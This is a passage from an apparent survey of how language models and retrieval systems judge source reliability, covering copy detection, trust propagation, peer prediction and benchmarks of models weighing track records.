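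The language model can also distort the scores by answering from memory. When a source's documents were irrelevant, the model still gave the right answer 26% of the time, so the source would have got credit for an answer its documents didn't contain. A filter that checks answers against the documents cut this to 4%. In a test with one reliable source and four unreliable ones that covered little, the filter raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%.

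With 1,000 sources, stopping after four relevant ones reduced the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had anything relevant gave 68.9% accuracy.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, by checking their claims against Google News.

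| Source | Claims | Estimated share true | Share fact-checkers found true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| X account | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but the test conditions were easy. The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so some of the news articles may have reported its verdicts. Fact-checkers also choose claims that seem to need checking, so 16.5% isn't the share of all Politician A's statements that are true. The researchers acknowledge that the method is harder to use on specialized topics, which have few other sources to compare.

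### Spreading a little feedback

A few human judgements can go further if a system knows how documents relate to each other. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present a system called TrustPropRAG that links documents when they come from the same source, support each other or contradict each other. It then gives each document $i$ a trust score $\tau_i$ between 0 and 1 by minimizing

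$$\sum_{\text{support}} w_{ij}(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2+\sum_{\text{contradict}} w_{ij}(\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2+\lambda\sum_{\text{feedback}}(\tau_i-y_i)^2 .$$

The first sum pulls together the scores of linked documents and of documents from the same source. The second pushes apart the scores of documents that contradict each other. The third pulls the score of each human-rated document towards $y_i$, which is near 1 for good ratings and near 0 for bad ones. The weights $w_{ij}$ reflect confidence in each link.

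In the bridge example, the blog and directory pages support each other and both contradict the archive page. Without feedback, the links fit equally well with trusting either the archive page or the other two. A single good rating for the archive page moves its score towards 1 and the other two scores towards 0.

The system ranks documents by trust (weighted 60%) and relevance (40%), then gives the model the top five with their trust scores. Li and Chen tested it on collections of about 800 to 1,000 documents, with invented false documents added for half of the questions. They simulated feedback on 30% of the documents. Across three question sets and three search methods, the system answered 3 to 11 percentage points more questions correctly than the best competing method.

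The competing methods didn't have the feedback, so a comparison between versions of the system is more informative. That comparison used GPT-4o-mini and two of the question sets.

| Version | Correct answers | True documents among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 31% | 51% |
| Feedback applied only to rated documents | 36% | 62% |
| Feedback spread through support and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
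| Feedback also spread within each source | 49% | 92% |

Spreading the feedback clearly helps, but the last row overstates how much. For these two question sets, the researchers invented the sources and never put true and false documents in the same one, so a single rating could show whether all of a source's documents were true. The third row is a better guide because real websites mix good and bad pages.

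Most of the benefit appeared with feedback on 10% of documents, and feedback helped even when 40% of the ratings were wrong. But those wrong ratings were random, whereas real users who believe the same myth will all reject the pages that correct it, and the system would spread their mistake. Computing time is another problem, because the system compares every pair of documents. Comparing the roughly 537,000 pairs among 1,037 documents took 18 minutes, and a collection a thousand times larger would have about a million times as many pairs.

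### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasts pose the same problem before any outcomes are known. Economists and computer scientists developed peer prediction to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. It scores each person's answers against other people's. Raw agreement would be a poor score, because two people who each say "no" to a random 90% of questions would still agree 82% of the time. Some methods therefore reward only agreement beyond what chance would produce.

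Another method treats the other forecasters' verdict as a faulty outcome and corrects for its errors. If the verdict is wrong with probability $e$, and $S$ is the Brier score, the corrected score is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,S(\text{verdict})-e\,S(\text{opposite})}{1-2e}.$$

Suppose someone gives 90% to an event that will happen, and the crowd's verdict is wrong 20% of the time. The corrected score is −0.257 when the verdict is "yes" and 1.077 when it is "no". The average of these scores, weighted by their 80% and 20% probabilities, is 0.01, the same Brier score the forecast would get from the real outcome. The correction works only if the crowd's errors are independent of the forecaster's and the method estimates the crowd's error rate, $e$, correctly.

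Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested five such methods on 14 datasets of human forecasts. Seven came from the Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven from studies at MIT. They averaged only the forecasts of people with the best peer scores, taking the top 10% or ten people, whichever was more. The table gives average Brier scores, halved to match the scale used so far.

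| Datasets | Simple average | Average pushed away from 50% | Selected forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven from tournaments | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.058–0.062 |
| Seven from MIT | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.160–0.172 |

Selection beat the simple average in both groups. In the tournaments, making the crowd's average more extreme worked slightly better and didn't require choosing anyone. But that adjustment reduced accuracy on the MIT questions, where crowds were wrong more often. The main advantage of selection is therefore that it worked reasonably well in both settings. On one tournament dataset and one MIT dataset, however, all five methods did worse than the simple average.

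### When agreement rewards errors

All these methods can fail when sources share mistakes. False stories can spread widely. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and reports of a second United Airlines bankruptcy that never happened.

If the directory copies every claim from the blog, the formula for three sources estimates both sites' accuracy at 100% and the archive's at 58%, although the archive is right 90% of the time. More data won't correct these estimates, because the two sites will keep agreeing.

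Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava give an example with five sources that list where five researchers work. Sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, with a few changes.

| Source | Correct answers | Matches with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The majority is wrong about three of the five researchers, so scoring sources by agreement ranks the only perfect source below the three that share the errors. Giving sources 3 and 4 more weight would then strengthen those errors.

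Shared mistakes can reveal copying, because two good sources will often give the same true answer but rarely the same false one. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava use this to calculate the probability of copying. With the settings they used for the bookstores, each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies them by about 400, and each difference divides them by 5. If the initial chance of copying is 20%, it falls to about 2% for sources 1 and 2, while copying between sources 3 and 4 becomes practically certain.

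The factor of 400 assumes 100 possible wrong answers. With only two, it falls to about 8, so copying is much harder to detect when there are few ways to be wrong.

The method also requires knowing which answers are false, which is what it is meant to determine. Accepting the majority's answers in this example would make sources 1 and 2 look like the copiers, because they would appear to share two false answers. The algorithm therefore repeatedly revises its estimates of truth and copying together. It reduces a detected copier's vote but doesn't remove it, because the copier may have added or checked some information itself. In the example, ignoring sources 4 and 5 gives the right answer for four researchers, and then giving source 1 more weight gives the right answer for the fifth.

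The researchers compared several methods on the bookstore data, which covered 877 stores and 1,263 books. They checked 100 books against the authors printed on the covers.

| Method | Correct author lists out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equal vote | 71 |
| Weights for accuracy, ignoring copying | 79 |
| Lower weights for copies, otherwise equal | 83 |
| Weights for accuracy and copying | 87 |

Accounting for copying helped more than accounting for accuracy, and doing both worked best. Accuracy weights that ignored copying were still useful here, but they did worse than an equal vote in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers.

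Copy detection took about three minutes on the bookstore data, compared with a fifth of a second for an equal vote. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that it can make truth discovery 10 to 100 times slower.

Sites can also evade copy detection. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 sites that copied everything from one bad source couldn't get one false claim accepted. Six sites were enough when they chose half of their other answers at random, and four were enough when they copied 80% of the answers of a site that was right about everything else. A group with an otherwise excellent record can therefore get a false claim accepted, although getting five accepted took more than 700 such sites.

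### Agreement with one's own beliefs

Judging a source by one's own beliefs can protect mistakes even when the mathematics is perfectly sound.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of three things, all of them false. A new source corrects them one after another. At first, the reader thinks the source is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time. After each correction, the reader uses the rules of probability to update both the belief in question and their trust in the source.

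| | Trust that the source is good | Confidence in the false belief after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 50% | 90% |
| First correction | 26% | 79% |
| Second correction | 11% | 85% |
| Third correction | 4% | 88% |

Each correction makes the reader trust the source less, so the next correction has less effect. If the reader had known from a verified record that the source was right 90% of the time, each correction would have reduced the reader's confidence to 50%. The updating would be reasonable if the reader really were right about 90% of such things, but the reader isn't, and nothing in the process reveals that. This fits the simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, in which adjusting trust helped agents who already had some correct knowledge.

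A language model that judges documents by what it remembers from training faces the same risk. Hwang and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of retrieval, which is to supply what the model doesn't know or has wrong. Their filter also matters because, if a model keeps answering from memory, a test meant to compare sources with each other starts comparing them with the model.

### Ratings of news sites

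Expert ratings of news sites avoid some of these problems. A false story doesn't raise a site's rating just because other sites copy it. Experts can also consider things that agreement among sites can't show, such as whether an outlet corrects its errors. The rating schemes that Ashkinaze and colleagues combined largely agreed, so the choice of scheme may not matter much.

But raters can agree about a site even when their ratings don't match the share of its claims that are true, because they may use the same criteria, know the same reputations or read each other's work.

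Ratings are judgements, not verified track records. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of a site's claims are true, so it can't go directly into a log-odds vote.

Ratings could still provide a good starting point for sites with short records. Someone could check 20 claims from each of 50 highly rated sites, 50 middling ones and 50 low-rated ones. These 3,000 checks would show how accurate sites at each rating level tend to be and how much their accuracy varies, which is enough to choose a Beta prior for a newly rated site.

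## Do language models already favour reliable sources?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about which news outlets, journals and institutions people trust, so they might favour reliable sources even without being given ratings or track records. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called Learn2Discern, which combines the 132 rated news sites described earlier with 4,248 questions that have numerical answers. The questions come from trivia collections, web searches, US opinion surveys and World Bank statistics.

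A model answers a question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973, and then answers again after being shown the figure one of the sites supposedly gave. The researchers produce that figure by multiplying the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, and they vary the multiplier independently of the site's reliability.

The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between a site's reliability rating and how far the model's answer moves. A score of 0 means the ratings make no difference. Truth discernment replaces the reliability rating with how much closer the site's figure is to the truth than the model's first answer. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct first answer when a site gave a wrong figure.

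| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
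| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |

Across about 670,000 trials, the overall correlation was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for popularity. Larger and newer models were generally better at recognising accurate figures and keeping correct answers, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so later models may do better.

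The correlations could understate what the models can do, because they mix questions whose answers differ enormously in size. An answer in the millions can move much further than a percentage. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing pairs of sites that gave the same figure for the same question. If ratings made no difference, a model would move its answer further for the better-rated site 50% of the time, counting ties as half. The 13 models scored 51% or 52%. At 52%, a model moved further for the better-rated site only four percentage points more often than for the worse-rated one.

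The results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed what the site said, or showed them the claim as a search result. They tested this because the models might have treated the earlier claims as hearsay, since only the user's word connected the figure to the site.

### Judging a site and using the judgement

A model could fail this test because it can't identify reliable sites, or because it can but doesn't use that ability when answering. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the site from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change their answers more for reliable sites. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' ratings, so the models could identify reliable sites moderately well. Source discernment with this prompt was 0.09 when measured against the experts' ratings and 0.46 when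 measured against the models' own.

Both causes therefore seem to matter. The models misjudge some sites, and they follow their own judgements only loosely, even when prompted to use them. The figure of 0.46 may overstate how closely they follow their ratings, because they rated each site after seeing its claim. A model that finds a claim absurd may rate the site low and keep its own answer because of the claim, not the site.

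Asking models to check whether their first answer was correct made them keep more correct answers, and asking them to think step by step improved two measures of how well they recognised accurate claims. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but also made models change their answers too much overall and abandon more correct ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to RAG systems because they take so little effort to add. That is sensible, although a correlation of 0.09 is still very weak.

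### Preferences between sources

Models respond much more strongly to sources when they have to choose between two. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They measured how far the answer shifted when they named a source for each table. The sources were also invented, so the models couldn't have learned about them in training.

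Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users. Government agencies came first in the combined ranking. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These preferences are reasonable when nothing else is known about a source. However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference, so these models are vulnerable to copying, much like a majority vote.

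Real source names also strongly affect models' preferences. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models equivalent news stories, research papers or products under different source names and asked which was better (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*). Some of the models' preferences depended sensibly on the subject. The models preferred papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of comparisons about health, but in only 19% of those about computer vision.

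Other preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the name, but only 53% of the time when it saw the organisation's handle on X. Models also reacted differently to a source's age when the prompt gave it in years rather than as a founding date. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers, but it favoured those with more when it chose between stories. Schuster and colleagues found similar reversals in 38 of 195 comparisons, so asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably predict what it will do.

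Source names can also matter more than content. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each of 3,855 news events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Telling the models not to be biased did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

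The same thing happens when newer models search the web. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, as agents that look for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements, according to a judge that couldn't see where the items came from, and rotated the search results so that each item appeared in every position. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer.

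To see how much these preferences matter, Song and colleagues compared pairs of items in which one met an extra requirement. The table covers cases where an agent chose exactly one of the two.

| Site with the worse item | Site with the better item | How often agents chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

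Hiding the sites' names and addresses weakened the preferences, and putting a preferred site's name on an item made agents choose it more often. Some of these preferences may be a reasonable response to missing information. If a search result doesn't mention whether a hotel offers parking, an agent might rely on background information about the booking site. Supplying the missing details reduced the preferences, and so did a prompt that countered the models' preconceptions about particular sites.

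None of these experiments checked whether the preferred sources had been more accurate in the past, so the strong preferences don't show good judgement. The preferences are also compatible with the near-zero results in Learn2Discern. When two items are equally good, even a slight preference can settle the choice. In Learn2Discern, a single site has to change an answer the model has already given, and the score rises only if the answer changes more for sites that experts rate highly.

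A model also needs more than source reliability to settle a disagreement. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for 458 questions, most of them chosen because their answers were likely to conflict. Expert annotators found different but compatible answers for 115 questions, conflicting opinions or research findings for another 115, outdated information for 62, and misinformation for only five. Weighting sites by past accuracy would help most with those five and perhaps with some of the outdated pages. On matters of opinion, reporting only the most reliable site's view would usually be a mistake. Asking models to identify the kind of conflict substantially improved their answers.

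### Records and accuracy figures in the prompt

When the prompt includes a source's track record, the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned about the source in training. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models a story about two villagers who forecast the river level each week. A 20-week log showed that one had been right 18 times and the other 10. When asked whom to consult, every model chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time.

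The models differed more in how much weight they gave the record. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave new forecasts between 16 and 41 points more credence when the better forecaster made them. With a Beta(1,1) prior, the forecasters' estimated reliabilities are 86% and 50%, so the gap should be about 36 points if a forecast was equally likely to be right or wrong at the outset. The gap was 38 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19 for GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning, and 16 for Llama 3.3 70B.

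Much smaller models have more trouble when the prompt states a source's accuracy as a percentage. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* compares how they respond to tips on four-option questions with how they should respond under the log-odds rule described earlier. By that rule, raising a predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds of the option it suggests. It added only 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the tip even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time, which should have ruled the option out. They could move away from an option when a professor said directly that it was wrong, so their difficulty was in turning the percentage into evidence.

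Tips from a dog added at least 2 to an option's log-odds, enough to raise its probability from 25% to about 71%. A tip from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still added about 0.44, enough to raise it from 25% to about 34%. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its effect but didn't remove it. These models have only about two billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading commercial systems. The researchers chose small models because they needed hundreds of answers to each question.

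A model also needs to account for a record's length, since a long record should be harder to overturn than a short one with the same accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Future* tests this with coin tosses, which have the same mathematical form as a source's list of right and wrong answers.

The researchers showed models 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as totals. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. From this they calculated how many tosses the original evidence was worth to each model. Suppose 75% of the original tosses were heads but only 25% of the new ones were:

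| What the original 64 tosses are worth to the model | Estimated share of heads after the new tosses |
|---|---|
| 9 tosses | 43% |
| 20 tosses | 53% |
| 64 tosses (the right weight) | 65% |
| 151 tosses | 70% |

Nine open models treated the 64 tosses as if there had been between 20 and 53 when the tosses were written out, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarised. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no more accurate than one with 8 billion. The wording of the question also changed the weight a model gave the tosses. The largest model treated the same summary as 9 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100, but as 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

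The models were no better at weighing statements from a source with a known accuracy. In one test, a source with a verified accuracy of 95% or 55% told the model how likely a coin was to land heads. When asked about the next 100 tosses, five of the six models gave this statement as much weight as between 11 and 288 tosses. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't change its estimate after 16 new tosses. Only Qwen3 32B discounted the statement at first and then dropped it when the tosses contradicted it, as a careful reasoner would.

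Reasoning in writing largely solved the problem. When three of the open models wrote down the totals before answering, they weighted the original 64 tosses as if there were between 58 and 67, however the tosses were presented. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both versions a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full list. The best current models can therefore weigh a simple record about right, but not all do so consistently.

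### Combining a claim with the model's own answer

A model usually favours some answers over others before it sees a source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how this initial preference combines with a source's answer, using 12 open models and more than ten million trials in arithmetic, logic and science. They measured the probability a model gave each possible answer, before and after suggesting one of them either in a sentence from the user or as the output of a tool.

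Let $q(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before the suggestion and $p(y)$ the probability afterwards. If the suggested answer is $v$, their law for its odds against any other answer is

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)}=(1+a)\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)}+\phi .$$

The number $\phi$ is how much the suggestion shifts the model's belief, which depends on things like the suggestion's source and how the prompt words it. The number $1+a$ is the weight on the model's earlier belief. Under the rules of probability, this weight stays at 1, because new evidence alone doesn't change how much the old evidence should count.

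In the nine models tested on arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model considers its own answer nine times as likely as the suggested one, a weight of 0.4 reduces that ratio to about 2.4 before the suggestion counts as evidence. The models seem to lose confidence in their own answer just because someone has proposed another.

In the study of dogs and professors, by contrast, small models kept a weight of about 0.9 to 1.1 on their earlier view. That study used multiple-choice questions and counted the models' final answers after they had reasoned, whereas Kawada and Kellis measured the probability of each answer directly. The loss of confidence may therefore depend on the task and on whether the model reasons first.

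The law also helps to show when a single trust score per source is enough. If a source is right with probability $r$, the push from its claim should be

$$\phi=\log\frac{r}{1-r}-\log \nu(v\mid y),$$

where $\nu(v\mid y)$ is the probability that the source would say $v$, given that it is wrong and the truth is $y$. If the source spreads its errors evenly over all the wrong answers, $\nu$ is always the same and every claim from that source deserves the same push. Otherwise, the right push depends on which answers are being compared.

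Suppose a website gives opening years for bridges and is right 90% of the time, with ten possible years for each bridge. In 80% of its mistakes, it gives the year before the bridge opened, when construction finished, and the rest are spread evenly over the other years. If the site says 1931, that multiplies the odds of 1931 over 1936 by 360. But it multiplies the odds of 1931 over 1932 by only about 11, because 1931 is the site's typical mistake for a bridge that opened in 1932. A trust score that assumes evenly spread errors would give a factor of 81 in both cases, which is much too high for comparing 1931 with 1932, the comparison that matters most.

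Errors mislead a model most when it tends to make the same ones. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. A model that checks only the last digit won't notice the mistake, and if it was already inclined to answer 137, the calculator will confirm its error. If two sources have the same error rate, the one that shares the model's typical mistakes therefore does more damage. This is a reason to be careful with advice from another language model, since language models often choose the same wrong answers.

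### Helpful to one model, harmful to another

The same source can improve a weak model's answers and make a strong model's worse. Let $G$ be a model's accuracy without the source, $P^+$ its accuracy when the source suggests a correct answer and $P^-$ its accuracy when the source suggests a wrong one. Consulting a source with reliability $r$ gives an overall accuracy of $rP^+ + (1-r)P^-$. If correct suggestions help more than wrong ones, this beats $G$ when

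$$r>\frac{G-P^-}{P^+-P^-}.$$

Kawada and Kellis call this break-even point the reliability frontier. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the source | 30% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the source is right | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy when the source is wrong | 10% | 50% |
| Break-even reliability | 24% | 83% |
| Accuracy with a source that is right 70% of the time | 70% | 84% |

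In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, identical evidence went from helpful to harmful as the models became more competent. The evidence more than doubled the weak model's accuracy but lowered the strong model's by six percentage points.

A strong model doesn't have to lose accuracy in this way. With accurate information about the source's reliability and typical mistakes, a model that weighed it correctly would never lower its expected accuracy by consulting the source. The loss occurs because the model accepts too many wrong suggestions from a source less accurate than itself. A rule based only on the source, such as "follow any source with accuracy above 70%", can therefore be wrong for a model that is strong on some questions and weak on others. A good track record is still useful, but the system also has to estimate how likely the model is to be right without the source.

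Bad advice can lower a model's performance even when the model can see everything it needs. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to find the highest reward on 96 maps. When the whole map and all rewards were visible, misleading directions lowered the success rate, compared with no advice, by about 19 percentage points for Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Applying a record to another subject

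The two river forecasters in Guan's story also explained events in the village. For example, one might blame a summer fever on goat pens near the river or on spirits from a burial ground. The table shows how many more points of credence the models gave a claim when it came from the forecaster with 18 correct forecasts than when it came from the one with 10.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural explanations | Spiritual explanations |
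|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 30 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41 | 18 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 3 | 0 |

Five of the six models applied the forecasting record to natural explanations, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave it about as much weight there as on new forecasts. That seems too much, because although someone who forecasts river levels well may be a careful observer in general, 20 forecasts are little evidence of whether they understand fevers. Llama's caution may be closer to the right level of trust, but the story has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show what that level is.

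The models barely applied the record to spiritual explanations. They may have rated those explanations as almost impossible from the start, so that the source could change the rating very little. Guan repeated the test in a village where everyone accepts that spirits exist. Qwen then applied the record to both kinds of explanation. Both Claude models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek still applied it more to natural explanations, so they seem to treat river forecasts as weak evidence of knowledge about spirits.

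The forecasters' accounts of their methods mattered too. In the original village, all six models trusted the better forecaster's natural explanations 5 to 18 points less when he credited his success to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, although his record was the same.

Models therefore limit trust by subject, but the limits don't always match what the source's record covers. They preferred a famous medical journal for medicine but not for computer vision, probably because they had read a lot about what it publishes. When they had only a short record of an unknown person's forecasts, most of them extended their trust to other questions about the natural world. A model could similarly trust a website too much on medicine because of its good record on sport.

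### Recognising an error and acting on it

Models are often better at choosing the more accurate source than at giving it the right weight. In the river story, the models almost always picked the better forecaster, but some gave the track record only about half the expected weight. In Learn2Discern, they rated sites moderately well but mostly ignored those ratings when they changed their answers. Better knowledge about sources would therefore solve only part of the problem.

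Kawada and Kellis found an extreme version of this gap. They asked models to check a proposed answer and, separately, to solve the problem after receiving the same proposal as a suggestion. In logic puzzles, models that correctly rejected a wrong proposal when checking it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. In some scientific problems, the figure reached 99.4%.

Ratings can also change when behaviour doesn't. Satla and Nagaraj showed models the same answers, labelled as either the model's own or another model's. Across 40 model versions, the average reliability rating was about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the answer was labelled as the model's own. But in a matched test of wrong answers, all 34 eligible versions corrected every one under either label. Ratings alone can mislead in either direction, so a tester checking whether a model uses reliability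 well has to vary the source and measure the effect on the model's answers.

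## How can a track record be built into a model's reasoning?

Researchers have tried to make a model weigh track records properly by changing what it reads first, how strongly it attends to each source, and whether it takes advice at all. Most of their experiments use other language models as the sources, because a model's answers to benchmark questions are easy to score.

### Ordinary training and unused records

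In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to use other models' track records. They gave two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, maths and programming questions along with two peers' answers. The prompt also included five earlier questions and both peers' answers to them. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers.

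After training, accuracy was between 84% and 87% when the peers showed their reasoning, up from between 49% and 66%. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles on the test question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the one with the terrible record was right. A model that relied on the records should have got almost every question wrong.

| Model and subject | Normal roles | Roles swapped | Both peers wrong |
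|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, maths | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, programming | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, programming | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

The swap barely mattered, so the models must have been comparing the two new answers and ignoring the records. When the peers gave only their final answers, the swap changed accuracy by between −11 and +8 points, still nothing like a collapse. (The maths percentages fit a test set of just 37 questions, in which case 11 points is four questions.)

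In learning to choose between answers, the models also became worse at working out their own, as the last column shows. When both peers were wrong, every model did worse than models trained the same way without peers, which got between 38% and 65% right.

### Writing the profile first

Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the past questions and the peers' answers to them, and writes a short profile of each peer's reliability. In the second, it gets these profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the raw history. The model therefore can't base the profiles on how convincing the new answers sound.

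In one version, the model writes the profile freely. In another, it must name the most trustworthy peer and receives a separate training reward for naming the correct one.

On programming questions with answers only, splitting the task raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%, even without training. With training, Qwen reached 77.0% with a free profile and 89.2% with the reward for naming the right peer. Adding the same reward to ordinary one-step training lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 55.4%. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers. The reward helped only when the model couldn't see those answers yet.

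The main tests used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Each model had four peers and five past questions. In the adversarial version, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three for wrong ones. The table shows results when the peers gave their reasoning and the model had to name the most trustworthy peer.

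| Model | MMLU-Pro: alone | Peers, no records | Peers and profile | GPQA: alone | Peers, no records | Peers and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
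| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The test sets had only 90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA, where each question is worth 2.5 points, so any one row could be luck. But naming a trusted peer beat having no records in 31 of 32 adversarial comparisons, which covered all eight models, both question sets, and peers with and without reasoning. These comparisons reuse the same questions, so they are weaker evidence than 32 separate tests.

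In a more natural version, the peers were four different models that all tried to answer correctly, and one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was much stronger than the rest. The profile helped in 23 of 32 comparisons and tied in four. The two Gemini models gained little, probably because a peer so similar to them added little.

The past questions came without correct answers, so the models had to mark their peers' work themselves and weren't using a verified track record. On MMLU-Pro, the five models checked for this identified the reliable peer at least 82% of the time. On GPQA, the two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, presumably because they couldn't tell which past answers were right. Marking the past answers as right or wrong in advance would be an obvious improvement.

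The peers also differed far more than most real sources do. In the adversarial version, a model that knew the answer to one past question could work out whom to trust, and Qwen 3-4B scored almost as well with two past questions as with five (87.8% against 90.0% on MMLU-Pro). Five questions would be much less informative about the archive and the blog from the bridge example. If the archive is right 90% of the time and the blog 60%, the archive would have more correct answers after five questions only 79% of the time.

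A profile can also lower a model's score. When all four peers gave wrong final answers on GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% without records but only 35.0% after naming a peer to trust. It scored 90.0% when it saw no peers. Adding the model's own independent reasoning to the second step raised the score from 35.0% to 55.0%. Models that write profiles are also vulnerable to a swap of roles, because they use the records.

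### Scaling attention to documents

A profile in the prompt works only if the model acts on it. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, instead change how much attention the model pays to each retrieved document. Their method starts with a credibility score $s_i$ for each document and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1:

$$\bar s_i=\frac{s_i-\min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}.$$

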